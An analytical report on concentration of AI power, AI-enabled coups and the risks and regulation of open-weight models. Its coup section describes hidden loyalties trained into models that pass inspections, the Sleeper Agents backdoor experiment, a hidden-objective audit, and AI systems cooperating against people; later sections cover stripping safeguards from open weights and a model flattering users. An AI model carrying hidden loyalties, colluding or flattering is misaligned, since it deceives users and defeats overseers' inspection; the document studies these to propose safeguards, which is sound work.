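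But Epoch AI counts models, and a company's new model often beats that company's own record. OpenAI made 10 of the 13 record-setting models released between September 2024 and June 2026, according to the September edition of Epoch AI's data. Google DeepMind made two and Anthropic made one. OpenAI led for 596 of the 635 days between the first and last of these releases (94%). Google led for 16 days in the spring of 2025 and 23 days at the end of that year. Anthropic took the lead on 9 June 2026. Epoch AI also treats any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even an increase within the margin of error.

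OpenAI's rivals were usually close behind, however. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model, and their scores differed by only 1.2 points, or about a month of progress. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. So one company has led most of the time, but its competitors could do the same things within a few months, at least judging by what has been made public.

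### Market power

The most familiar objection to this concentration is economic. Brookings argues that the large technology companies could use their hold on data, computing power and models to decide who gets to compete. Suppose a start-up builds bookkeeping software on one developer's model. The developer could double the model's price, withdraw the version the software relies on, or launch its own bookkeeping product and keep the model's best features for itself. When OpenAI changed how outside programs connected to GPT-3.5, hundreds of applications needed a costly migration.

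Closed models account for about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, according to MIT and Georgia Tech research cited by Brookings, even though open models are often cheaper and increasingly comparable in performance. Brookings attributes this to lock-in, which happens when developers build applications around features that only one provider offers and then can't easily leave.

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist who worked at Microsoft for 13 years, makes the case for many competing AI systems in the interview *Plural AI* (Naam, 2026). He argues that language models lack the network effects that tie customers to an operating system, and that the cost of switching between models can stay close to zero.

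Both are probably right about some customers. Someone who uses a chatbot to edit letters can switch in a minute, while a bank that has spent a year testing one model's behaviour in its own systems can't. The revenue figures don't settle the matter, since customers may pay for closed models simply because they are better. Knowing how many business customers leave within a few months of a competitor getting ahead would be more informative.

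Competition law is the usual remedy for such problems. Authorities can block mergers, punish a dominant company for excluding its rivals, or order it to let customers move their data. In September 2025, for example, an American judge barred Google from making exclusive distribution contracts, including for its Gemini chatbot, after finding that it had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Brookings wants lawmakers to go further and prevent bottlenecks before one company dominates.

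A company can have great market power without being able to threaten a government, and the reverse may also be true. Competition authorities look at prices, contracts and market shares. A developer that kept its best model entirely for its own use would have no market share for that model, no matter how much it could do with it.

### Why coups might need fewer people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize control of a state, including an established democracy.

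They start, much as Scott Alexander does, from the fact that rulers depend on soldiers, officials and workers who can refuse orders. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. An army commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out, and that he hadn't obeyed. The lawmakers voted to end martial law less than three hours after Yoon declared it.

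Machines that replaced these people would remove that protection, unless someone deliberately built a substitute. Current systems can't replace them, so the argument is about later ones that match or exceed people at most of the relevant jobs.

In 2023, OpenAI's employees overruled the board and brought the chief executive back by threatening to resign. The threat worked because the company needed them, and they could have used the same power against the chief executive. If AI systems did most of the research, such a threat would carry much less weight.

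Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three ways in which AI could make a coup easier.

A head of state or a general could replace staff with AI systems that obey only that leader. They could do this openly and give cost or speed as the reason. Soldiers in many democracies have a duty to refuse clearly illegal orders, but a military AI system would refuse them only if its builders had trained it to.

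Someone at an AI developer could give a model a hidden loyalty, training it to behave normally in tests while secretly serving one person. An army might then buy robots controlled by that model, which could pass every inspection and later take part in a coup. If AI systems help to build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on, so one act of tampering could affect every later model.

A few executives or officials could have exclusive access to a model that is far better than any human at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons. They could use it to gain influence gradually until nobody could stop them.

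These dangers can also combine. A president commands an army but may not know how to alter a model. A developer's chief executive has no army, but one with exclusive access to a model could use it to plant a hidden loyalty in software that the government then installs.

There is some experimental evidence about hidden loyalties. Evan Hubinger and colleagues, in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove this behaviour. A lasting loyalty to a person would be much more complex, because it would have to guide a model through many situations its trainer never imagined. But the experiment suggests that a developer couldn't count on standard safety training to remove a planted loyalty.

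In another experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. Four teams are a small sample, but if the result holds more generally, a government that buys a model without the right to inspect its weights and training data may be unable to tell whose interests it serves.

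### The proposed safeguards

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers' written rules for how their models should behave to forbid helping anyone seize power, including the developer's own staff and government customers. They also want developers to audit their models for hidden loyalties, secure them against tampering, and share their most capable systems with several independent groups so that no one has sole use of them.

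They want governments to decide in advance which official uses of AI are legitimate, oversee frontier developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

Using several suppliers is probably the easiest of these measures to adopt, because armies already do it for other equipment. If three companies each provided the software for a third of an army's drones, a hidden loyalty in one company's software would affect only that third of the drones. This wouldn't help if all three built on the same underlying model.

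Rules against assisting a coup are harder to apply, since plotters can divide the work into harmless-looking tasks. One AI system might draw up a duty roster while another changes the door codes at a television station, and neither would have the whole plan. A leader can also begin a coup by using legal emergency powers. A model that refused every request connected with a state of emergency couldn't help with earthquake relief, so someone has to specify when it should start refusing.

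### Could a company overpower a government?

A coup normally involves people who already hold some official power. Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that a private company could threaten a government by itself, even if its AI did exactly what the company wanted.

Ajeya Cotra starts from the premise that people need AI to defend against AI. Developers already need it to find and repair software flaws fast enough, because other AI systems can find the same flaws. Auditors may come to need it to detect fraud, and armies to fight other armies' machines. This works as long as the defender's AI is roughly as good as the attacker's. If one company had far better AI than everyone else, others might have to rely on that company's own systems for adequate protection against them.

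She thinks this could happen if AI greatly speeds up AI research, because a lead of a few months would then represent a much larger difference in ability. The arithmetic is fairly simple. Suppose a company automates enough of its research to make progress five times as fast as before, and its nearest rival is three months behind. The rival reaches the same point three months later and then speeds up by the same amount. In the meantime, the leader has made

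3 months × 5 = 15 months

of progress at the earlier rate. The rival is still three months behind on the calendar, but the difference in ability is five times as large. At 14 points a year, a normal three-month lead is worth 3.5 points on Epoch AI's index, and fifteen months of progress is worth 17.5. That is about the distance between Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model of March 2025, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. By the same calculation, the average Chinese lag of seven months would become 35 months of earlier progress, or almost three years.

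The result depends on what the rival can do while it catches up. If it could double its own research speed by buying access to good enough AI, it would need only a month and a half to reach the point where the leader sped up. The leader would have made seven and a half months of progress by then, so the gap would be half as large as it would be without that access. The gap would also shrink if research ran short of chips or good ideas, but it would keep growing if each improvement made the next one faster.

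Cotra describes two ways a company could use such a lead. It could secretly train its AI to obey the company and then sell it to the police and the army, which would leave the government dependent on systems the company controlled. Or it could keep the AI for itself and use it to develop weapons that could threaten even the American military.

### Has the acceleration started?

The weakest part of Cotra's argument is probably its assumption that AI progress will accelerate. Among models that set record scores, those Epoch AI classes as non-reasoning improved by about 6 points a year, compared with 14 for reasoning models. That was a large change, but the top score then rose in roughly a straight line from September 2024 to June 2026. If AI were speeding up AI research, one would expect the line to curve upwards.

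A straight line doesn't rule this out. A point on the index doesn't represent a fixed amount of progress, so equal gains may reflect increasingly difficult advances. AI may also be making researchers faster while the remaining problems get harder, so that the two effects roughly cancel out. And because the index mostly covers released models, a company that had begun to accelerate in private could still look ordinary in the data. Still, as of September 2026, public scores don't show the self-sustaining acceleration that would turn a three-month lead into a political threat.

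### Can competing laboratories check one another?

Naam agrees with Davidson and his co-authors that concentrated power is dangerous, and considers it the greatest risk from AI. He was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and grew up hearing his family's stories about the government lying to its citizens. He compares AI to the printing press, citing a 1501 decree in which Pope Alexander VI called for full control over the presses to prevent the spread of evil. Naam thinks the Pope had good reason to fear for the Church, but not for the world.

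His remedy is competition. He thinks several companies with closed models would be much safer than one, and that open-weight models would add to that safety. He would like developers to use their AI systems to check one another's. Wide access would also help defenders secure their websites and software. He expects attacks to get worse in the short term, because attackers adopt new tools faster, but he thinks defence has the advantage in the long run.

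Competition is a good answer to exclusive access as long as the competitors have similar capabilities. If five companies can all find the same software flaws, a bank attacked with one company's model can defend itself with another's. Competition works poorly if one company gets fifteen months ahead, because the others may not understand what its systems are doing. Competitors also can't examine a model that a company never sells. Naam's proposal would work much better if developers had to give each other access to their internal models, which they would resist for commercial reasons.

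Cotra raises two further difficulties. Companies that are nearly level have less time to spend on safety, because they could lose the lead by pausing for two months. Developers also train their AI systems in broadly similar ways, so if several systems had goals their developers never intended, they might cooperate against people instead of checking one another, as in the fictional scenario *AI 2027*.

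Competition has almost no effect on the danger from loyal AI workforces. A president who wanted obedient machines could use an ordinary model that several companies offered, as long as it could do the work and the president could set its instructions. The loyal workforce therefore seems the most robust of the three risk factors, although it still requires AI and robots much more capable than today's.

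### What could a government do to stop a company?

Companies face physical limits that Cotra's argument may underestimate. A developer has no army, and its data centres are large and need an enormous amount of electricity. If its executives openly defied the courts, police could arrest them and the power company could disconnect the data centres. Even a brilliant weapon design would require factories, materials and tests, which take time and are hard to hide. An open attack by an AI company on a major government is therefore implausible with anything like current robots.

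These physical limits matter less if the company doesn't need to fight. Hacking and persuading officials or voters don't require a factory. A government might also be slow to disconnect a company whose software already ran the country's tax system, hospitals and air defences. The physical limits wouldn't restrain a head of state, who already commands the army and police.

The law gives governments further powers over companies, including inspections, contracts and, in an emergency, seizure. A commenter on Cotra's post thinks governments are more likely to take partial or full control of AI companies than to be overpowered by them. Government control would move the danger of concentrated power from the company to the state.

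Cotra proposes two rules. Companies would have to let anyone buy any model they use internally, and they would have to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. They would also need internal controls to stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly training a model to do otherwise. An outside body would check compliance with both rules.

The first rule would directly address exclusive access. It would also narrow the gap in the earlier calculation, because rivals could use the leader's AI in their own research. But some internal models, especially those good at hacking, may be too dangerous to sell to everyone. The rule would force a developer to sell such a model anyway or stop using it, even for repairing software. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's proposal to share these models with several independent groups is better for such cases, though they don't specify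 who would choose the groups.

The second rule would protect the public from executives more than from rulers, because a leader who controls the legislature can change the law, and a model trained to obey the law would then help enforce the new one. The rule would also have to specify whose interpretation of the law the model follows when a president and a court disagree, which is likely in the situations where obedience matters most.

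### What evidence would help to settle the dispute?

The trend in capabilities is the easiest evidence to check. Epoch AI estimates a 90% probability that, if the trend continues, a record-setting model released on 1 January 2027 will score between about 166 and 176. One score above that range could be a fluke, but several in a row, each further above the trend, would support Cotra's view that small leads are about to become large ones. Another year of steady progress would make her scenario less urgent.

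The gap between companies matters as much as the overall speed. Naam's case would be stronger if the lead kept passing between companies and the second-placed developer stayed within a month or two of the leader. It would be weaker if one company kept pulling further ahead, even if it replaced its own top model every seven weeks. The public index can't show how far ahead companies' internal models are, so regulators would need developers to report those models' scores confidentially. A growing gap between internal and released models would be a warning sign.

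Researchers could also test whether rivals can check one another. One developer could plant a hidden loyalty in a model, and others could try to find it using their own AI systems and only a normal customer's access. If they regularly found it, that would support Naam, but regular failure would suggest that competition can't replace inspections that include access to weights and training data.

The most useful evidence about the danger of AI workforces is in military and police contracts. These contracts would be reassuring if they required several people in separate institutions to approve any change to a system's instructions, and required the system to keep records that a court or parliament could read. If one official could change the instructions alone, the danger would grow with every job the system took over, whichever company had built it.

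Naam says he would change his mind if he believed that one AI model alone could pose a material risk of human extinction. This is a strange test for someone who fears dictatorship more than most other dangers. A company or president could use AI to take permanent control of a country without killing anyone, and by this test Naam would have no reason to reconsider whether competition had been enough to prevent it.

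## What is gained and what is risked when anyone can download a model?

Naam's answer to concentrated power includes open-weight models, which no company can withdraw once others have copies. People who fear misuse worry about these models for the same reason. Much of the dispute is about how much a particular release adds to existing dangers, and whether any law could have stopped the release.

### What a copy of the weights allows

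A person who has a model's weights can run and retrain it and, unlike a customer of a closed model, can also study its inner workings and share altered versions. A hospital can use the model without sending patient records to a supplier, and an engineering firm can train it further on its own manuals.

These freedoms also help people who want to misuse the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who runs a model can leave out the separate programs developers use to screen requests and answers. People have published thousands of text models retrained to disable their safeguards. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

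Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they train it on ordinary data, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, wrote this voluntary framework with Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), a developer that publishes the weights of its own models.

The largest models are harder to run privately. A model with a trillion weights, stored at half a byte each, needs 500 gigabytes of memory just to load, far more than a home computer has. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the most capable open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. But anyone with a credit card can rent a suitable server by the hour, so these groups may not need to be very rich.

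### Why nobody can recall a release

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Casper and colleagues note that people have since downloaded the model from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If testers found a similar fault in it, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but each user would have to choose to install it. Products built on the old version would also keep the fault unless their makers updated them.

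A developer can release a closed model later but can't withdraw an open one once people have downloaded it. This is a good reason to delay a release when the evidence is unclear, since a few more months of testing may reveal a danger. It isn't a reason to refuse every release, because many models clearly can't do much harm.

### Measuring what a release adds

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. Almost any useful technology helps some criminals, so the fact that a model could help one is weak evidence against publishing it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, proposes a six-step method for assessing marginal risk. The invented example below applies it to a gang that wants to break into regional banks.

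1. **Identify the threat.** The gang has three competent programmers and $50,000. It would download the model and use it to find flaws in the banks' online systems.
2. **Estimate the existing risk.** The gang can already buy stolen passwords, use ordinary hacking software or reach a closed model through someone else's account. Suppose it would get into 10 banks out of 100.
3. **Examine the existing defences.** Banks install security updates and monitor their networks, and the police sometimes catch the gang. The 10 banks are those where these defences fail.
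4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** Researchers could have test teams attack copies of the banks' systems, some with the new model and some with older tools. If the new model raised the number of successes to 12, it would add two break-ins per 100 banks.
5. **Ask how easily defenders could respond.** The banks can run the same model to find their own flaws. If half of them did so quickly enough, the increase might be only one.
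6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The result could be much worse if the gang were more skilled or the banks took months to repair their software.

Zhang (2026) finds in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that developers' tests often leave the imagined attacker vague. Zhang recommends that developers specify six of the attacker's attributes in advance, including technical skill, money and available time. Otherwise one developer may test whether a model helps a beginner while another tests whether it helps a professional, and nobody can compare the results.

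In 2024, Kapoor and his co-authors judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software flaws but considerable for sexual images made without consent. Their judgement on hacking may now be out of date. In a November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China cite an unnamed American developer, which found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks by itself about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees add that removing the Zhipu model's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. The unnamed developer may compete with Zhipu, but the American standards agency NIST also called the model the most cyber-capable open-weight release so far.

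The committees also describe a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in September and October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This shows that criminals use open-weight models, but it isn't yet evidence of marginal risk, because it isn't known whether the attacker could have succeeded with older tools. DeepSeek also sells access to its models over the internet, so the attacker may not have needed the weights.

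### Small increases can add up

The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, raises an objection to judging each release by its marginal risk: many small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose five developers each publish a model in turn, and each model lets the gang into two more banks per 100 than the one before. Every developer can truthfully say its release made little difference, but together the five releases have raised the gang's total from 10 banks per 100 to 20.

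An analyst can avoid part of this problem by comparing every new model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023. But a developer deciding whether to publish still has good reason to ask what its own release would change, since withholding a model does little if an equally capable one is already available. A legislature can influence all the developers in its country at once, so it should consider the combined effect of their releases. A low marginal risk is therefore a poor argument against any law, because it measures only the effect of a single release.

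### What OpenAI tested before releasing gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI made the best-known attempt to measure what a harmful modification of a model could achieve. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Eric Wallace and colleagues, describes the work. Developers ordinarily test a model as they would release it, but an attacker would use an altered version. OpenAI therefore trained versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared them with o3, one of its closed models, and with other companies' open-weight models.

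The altered versions generally did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "high" risk level in both subjects. But on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3, Zhang reports. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did about as well, and the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI published the model after concluding that the release might add slightly to what open-weight models could do in biology but wouldn't advance them substantially.

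The design was much better than a test of the unaltered model, because it allowed for changes users might make after downloading it. But OpenAI chose the tests, ran them and had a commercial interest in the result. A test score also can't show whether a person with the model could produce a pathogen in a real laboratory. Since OpenAI used recent open-weight models as a baseline, its result is an example of the accumulation that Bengio and colleagues worry about.

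### How far behind are open-weight models?

The gap between closed and open-weight models affects both the risk of a new release and the time available to prepare for it. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task (cited in Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). The UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to eight months in December 2025. The recent average on Epoch AI's broader index, as noted earlier, is four months. Part of the apparent fall may come from differences in method, but none of these estimates suggests that open-weight models are falling further behind.

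The House Homeland Security Committee thinks it is no longer safe to assume that China lags by six months in areas such as cybersecurity. But in its main example, the Zhipu model matched Mythos Preview after five months, which fits the older estimates quite well. The bigger change is that the best closed models can now break into computer systems, so a five-month lag matters much more than it did when they could just write a decent essay.

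The lag gives defenders time. If a closed model can find a flaw in April and an open-weight model can't find it until September, a software company has five months to fix it. This helps only if a defence can be ready in that time. In a July 2026 post, Amodei warns that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case.

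Part of the Chinese progress may also depend on American models. The House committees say that federal investigators found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and train their own on them. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, had described this unauthorised distillation to the select committee in April as part of an illicit campaign. Amodei says that distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier but not past it. If he is right, better protection against distillation would make open-weight models lag further behind without any law against publishing them.

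### Can developers make safeguards that last?

No one has yet found a safeguard that survives every change to a model. Casper and colleagues think that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removal expensive. A price of $5 million instead of $5,000 would deter most criminals but few governments.

The most promising method is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, because it is harder to teach a model a missing subject than to extract information it has already learned. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats before training models with about 7 billion parameters. The models still lacked this knowledge after a large amount of later training on the subject, and they did no worse on unrelated tasks. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, though it also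 discarded many harmless documents. The models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool.

OpenAI's team, however, found filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues suggest that it works better for removing knowledge of a whole scientific field than for removing a narrow topic or shaping a behavior such as refusing harmful requests. Hacking is particularly difficult to filter because the knowledge that helps someone attack a program also helps its owner repair it. Removing all that knowledge would make a model safer but much less useful for programming. Filtering may therefore become a reasonable condition for releasing models strong in biology, but hacking will need other protections.

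### What users gain

Lower cost is the benefit with the clearest evidence. According to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), a column on the House committees' report, American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. At that extreme, a firm that spends $30,000 a month on an American model could pay $1,000 for a Chinese one. These prices are for hosted access. The committees didn't estimate what it costs a firm to run a model itself, and a firm that would rarely use an expensive server might save nothing.

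The benefit to privacy depends on who hosts the model. A firm that runs a Chinese model on its own machines doesn't have to send data to China, whereas a firm that uses the developer's service does. Local models can also work without an internet connection, and Tse and colleagues add that users can adapt them to languages the large developers neglect.

Researchers gain access to the model's weights, which many methods of studying how a model reaches its answers require. Casper and colleagues report that the release of DeepSeek's R1 allowed independent safety research on a model near the frontier. The earlier experiment on hidden objectives suggests how valuable access to both weights and training data can be, but a developer that releases the weights may still keep its data private.

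Downloading a model makes users less dependent on its supplier. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it couldn't check every user's nationality, according to Khawam (2026) in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The next day, Z.AI released the weights of GLM-5.2 and advertised access without borders, according to Lawfare. A company that had downloaded GLM-5.2 could keep using it whatever Washington, Beijing or Z.AI later decided.

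This independence covers only the copy a company already has. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its best models. A firm that relies on a free new model every few months could therefore still depend on its supplier. It also needs chips or a cloud provider. Two years earlier, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) warned in *Open-Access AI* that open weights are no panacea for democratising AI or making it accountable.

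There is much less evidence about the effect on the whole economy. Özcan and colleagues cite a study finding that open-source software may add about 2.2% to national incomes in the long run, but they acknowledge that few studies have measured the effect of open-weight models.

### American firms and Chinese models

The House committees spent seven months examining why American companies choose Chinese open-weight models. They collected documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, DoorDash has approved several Chinese model families, and Anysphere built its own programming model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Three companies can't represent the American economy, but Uren reports that all three said they chose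 models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility.

For a wider measure, the committees used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models. In August 2026, 60% of the tokens requested from the United States went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The committees think such figures could greatly understate the use of open-weight models, because they miss companies that run models privately. They could also overstate it, because developers use OpenRouter partly to compare prices, while many large businesses buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The OpenRouter figure is hard to reconcile with research cited by Brookings, which found that closed models had about 80% of usage. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of shares across the whole market.

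The committees compare Chinese models with equipment from Huawei, which small American telephone companies bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace such equipment. The committees fear that replacing AI models will be harder, because someone can rename a model, alter it and build it into another product without saying where it came from. They also warn that ordinary tests may miss harmful behaviour hidden in a model.

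Uren finds the warning about hidden behaviour vague, because any AI system could have faults that are hard to detect. DoorDash told the committees that it treats everything its models produce as untrusted and checks any action they propose, which is sensible with a model from any country. But a hidden instruction in a programming model used by thousands of firms could do a lot of damage before anyone noticed, and an American company would be easier to sue or inspect afterwards. The comparison with Huawei fits critical infrastructure better than a chatbot that changes holiday bookings.

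Anysphere told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. SpaceX, which bought Anysphere in August, develops the Grok models, so it also has a commercial reason to phase out the Chinese ones.

### The July letter and its critics

In July 2026, Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a much lower price. American officials considered sanctions, and the technology industry responded with an open letter dated 24 July. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces the letter and lists its signatories, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits*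 (2026).

The signatories argue that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and keep customers from being tied to one provider. They admit that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they oppose a ban, because defenders need models as capable as those attackers have, and because relying on a few closed models creates a few points of failure. They ask the government to fund computing and shared datasets, and to avoid "premature restrictions". Many of the signatories would profit from wide use of open-weight models. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs them, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out the servers. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, but the number of signatures adds little evidence about safety.

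Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In his post for Anthropic, Amodei says that the company has never advocated banning open-weight models, and he calls those without dangerous abilities a public good. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI for its army and secret police, whether or not it publishes the weights. To reduce that risk, he would restrict chip sales to China and stop large-scale distillation. To address misuse by others, he wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He doubts the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks tests should settle the question.

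Amodei's position is less permissive than it may sound. In June, he wrote that governments should be able to block dangerous deployments (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Combined with mandatory tests, this would prohibit any open-weight model that failed. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* calls his statement ambiguous for a similar reason. It adds that the letter doesn't properly address dangerous hacking abilities, although the industry expects open-weight models to have them within a year. If the finding about Zhipu's model is right, open-weight models had them within months.

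The programmer antirez replies to Amodei that leaks are the real danger. A disloyal employee could copy a closed model before testing is finished, whereas developers release open-weight models after testing them, when similar models have been on sale for a while. This is a strong argument for protecting closed weights. But a thief may keep a stolen model for private use, while a public release makes a model available to everyone at once. Also, no law guarantees that the developer of an open-weight model has tested it thoroughly.

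The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, sees a greater danger in the government favouring one kind of model, which could reduce competition and give officials more power over access to information. It cites the Hugging Face break-in as a case where the flexibility of open models helped the victim find out what was happening, but wrongly names Claude as the attacker. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance also wants to preserve access and says companies in many sectors benefit from lower costs. Neither position rules out testing the few most capable models before release.

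### Where could a law restrict a release?

| Measure | Where officials could enforce it | Effect of foreign releases |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment before release | At the developer, before it publishes the weights | A foreign developer can publish without a test |
| Tiered openness | At the developer, each time it widens access | A rival's open release can make the delay pointless |
| Hosting duties | At download sites and cloud companies | The duties can cover foreign models, but not foreign hosts or private copies |
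| Export controls | At chip suppliers, or at developers that still hold their weights | The controls may slow foreign developers but can't stop them from publishing |
| Ban on use | At government agencies and law-abiding businesses | Criminals can still download the model abroad |

The best time to assess a model is before release, while the developer still has the only copy. But tests are better at detecting danger than at ruling it out. Zhang quotes the computer scientist David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests of a model "cannot show that it is safe". Tse and colleagues argue that developers should set stricter limits for open-weight models, because they can't add protections after release. Z.AI helped write that advice two months after its own model caused such alarm, and its next few releases will show how seriously the company takes it.

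Someone also has to decide what happens when a model fails a review. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that mandatory reviews need a ban on models that fail them. A ban would turn the review into a licence, with the problems of delay and official discretion that licences bring.

Özcan and colleagues propose a gentler version, tiered openness, in which a developer shares more as it demonstrates that it can manage the risks. For example, it could start with hosted access, then give the weights to selected researchers, and publish them after several months without serious misuse. The developer would learn from real use while it could still change its mind. But a licence that forbids certain uses can't replace these stages. People in China allegedly used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes even though the licence prohibited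 it.

Governments could regulate the companies that host a model after it is published. The Trump administration has reportedly considered making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Lawfare. Liability for every Chinese model would penalise many harmless uses along with the few dangerous ones. A narrower rule could require download sites to remove specific models that had failed a government test, and cloud companies to stop running them. This rule would matter most for very large models, because few people can run them on their own equipment. But download sites would struggle to recognise altered copies under new names, and a cloud company might have to inspect its customers' private work to find out which model they were running.

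Export controls are poorly suited to files that anyone can download. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights. The government began to rescind it that May, before companies had to comply, as *The Open Weight Paradox* recounts. Just Security expects controls on open models to be porous and prefers basing the way each model is released on its risk. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. Chips provide one, which is why Amodei concentrates on them. In November 2026, the Commerce Department announced a rule barring Chinese companies from using restricted chips through foreign data centres.

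Officials have also considered adding more Chinese developers to the Entity List, which restricts what Americans may supply to listed companies. SiliconANGLE says this would effectively stop American companies from accessing those developers' models without a licence. Zhipu's case raises doubts about that, because the company is already on the list and still publishes models that anyone can download.

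A complete ban would mostly affect people who obey the law. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) asks whether the government could implement one at all. A ban might also violate the right to free speech. In 2000, an American appeals court held that the constitution protects encryption source code as speech, but it is unclear whether the same applies to model weights. Even an imperfectly enforced ban would stop some careless or impulsive criminals by removing a model from the main websites, but it would do little against the organised groups most able to use a frontier model.

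Bans on government use are much easier to enforce, because the government controls its own purchases. An order made public in October 2026 already excludes DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems. The House committees want to extend the exclusion to all Chinese models in federal systems and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. That would reduce the danger from hidden behaviour, but criminals could still use the same models. The two chairmen who published the report are Republicans, and the incoming Democratic majority will decide which recommendations the committees pursue.

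### Europe's exemption and its limit

The EU AI Act gives open-weight developers lighter duties. A developer that publishes a model's weights, architecture and information on how to use it, under a free and open-source licence, doesn't have to prepare the usual technical documentation for regulators and customers. It must still meet the Act's duties on copyright and training data. The Act also exempts free and open-source AI systems built on such models, unless the system is prohibited, high-risk (such as a hospital's diagnostic tool) or subject to transparency duties.

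Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer loses the exemption for open models if its licence forbids commercial use or requires companies with many users to get a separate agreement. Llama 2's limit of 700 million monthly users would fail this test, as would the new Chinese licences that make large customers negotiate.

The exemption also ends once a model poses systemic risk. DeepSeek's V3 falls below the compute threshold, but the 200-billion-parameter model from the earlier calculation exceeds it, so its developer would have the same duties as the developer of a closed model. The limit makes sense because publishing the weights doesn't make a dangerous model less dangerous. But monitoring is much harder for an open-weight developer, so the voluntary code of practice emphasises precautions before release, as Özcan and colleagues explain. If the AI Office later ordered a recall, it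 would not remove the copies that users had already downloaded.

### Offering an alternative

If American firms use Chinese models mainly because they are good and cheap, better American ones would reduce that use without a ban. The House committees recommend a national programme that would give developers public computing power, shared testing facilities and lawful access to American frontier models for training. Uren considers this their best idea. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open-weight models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

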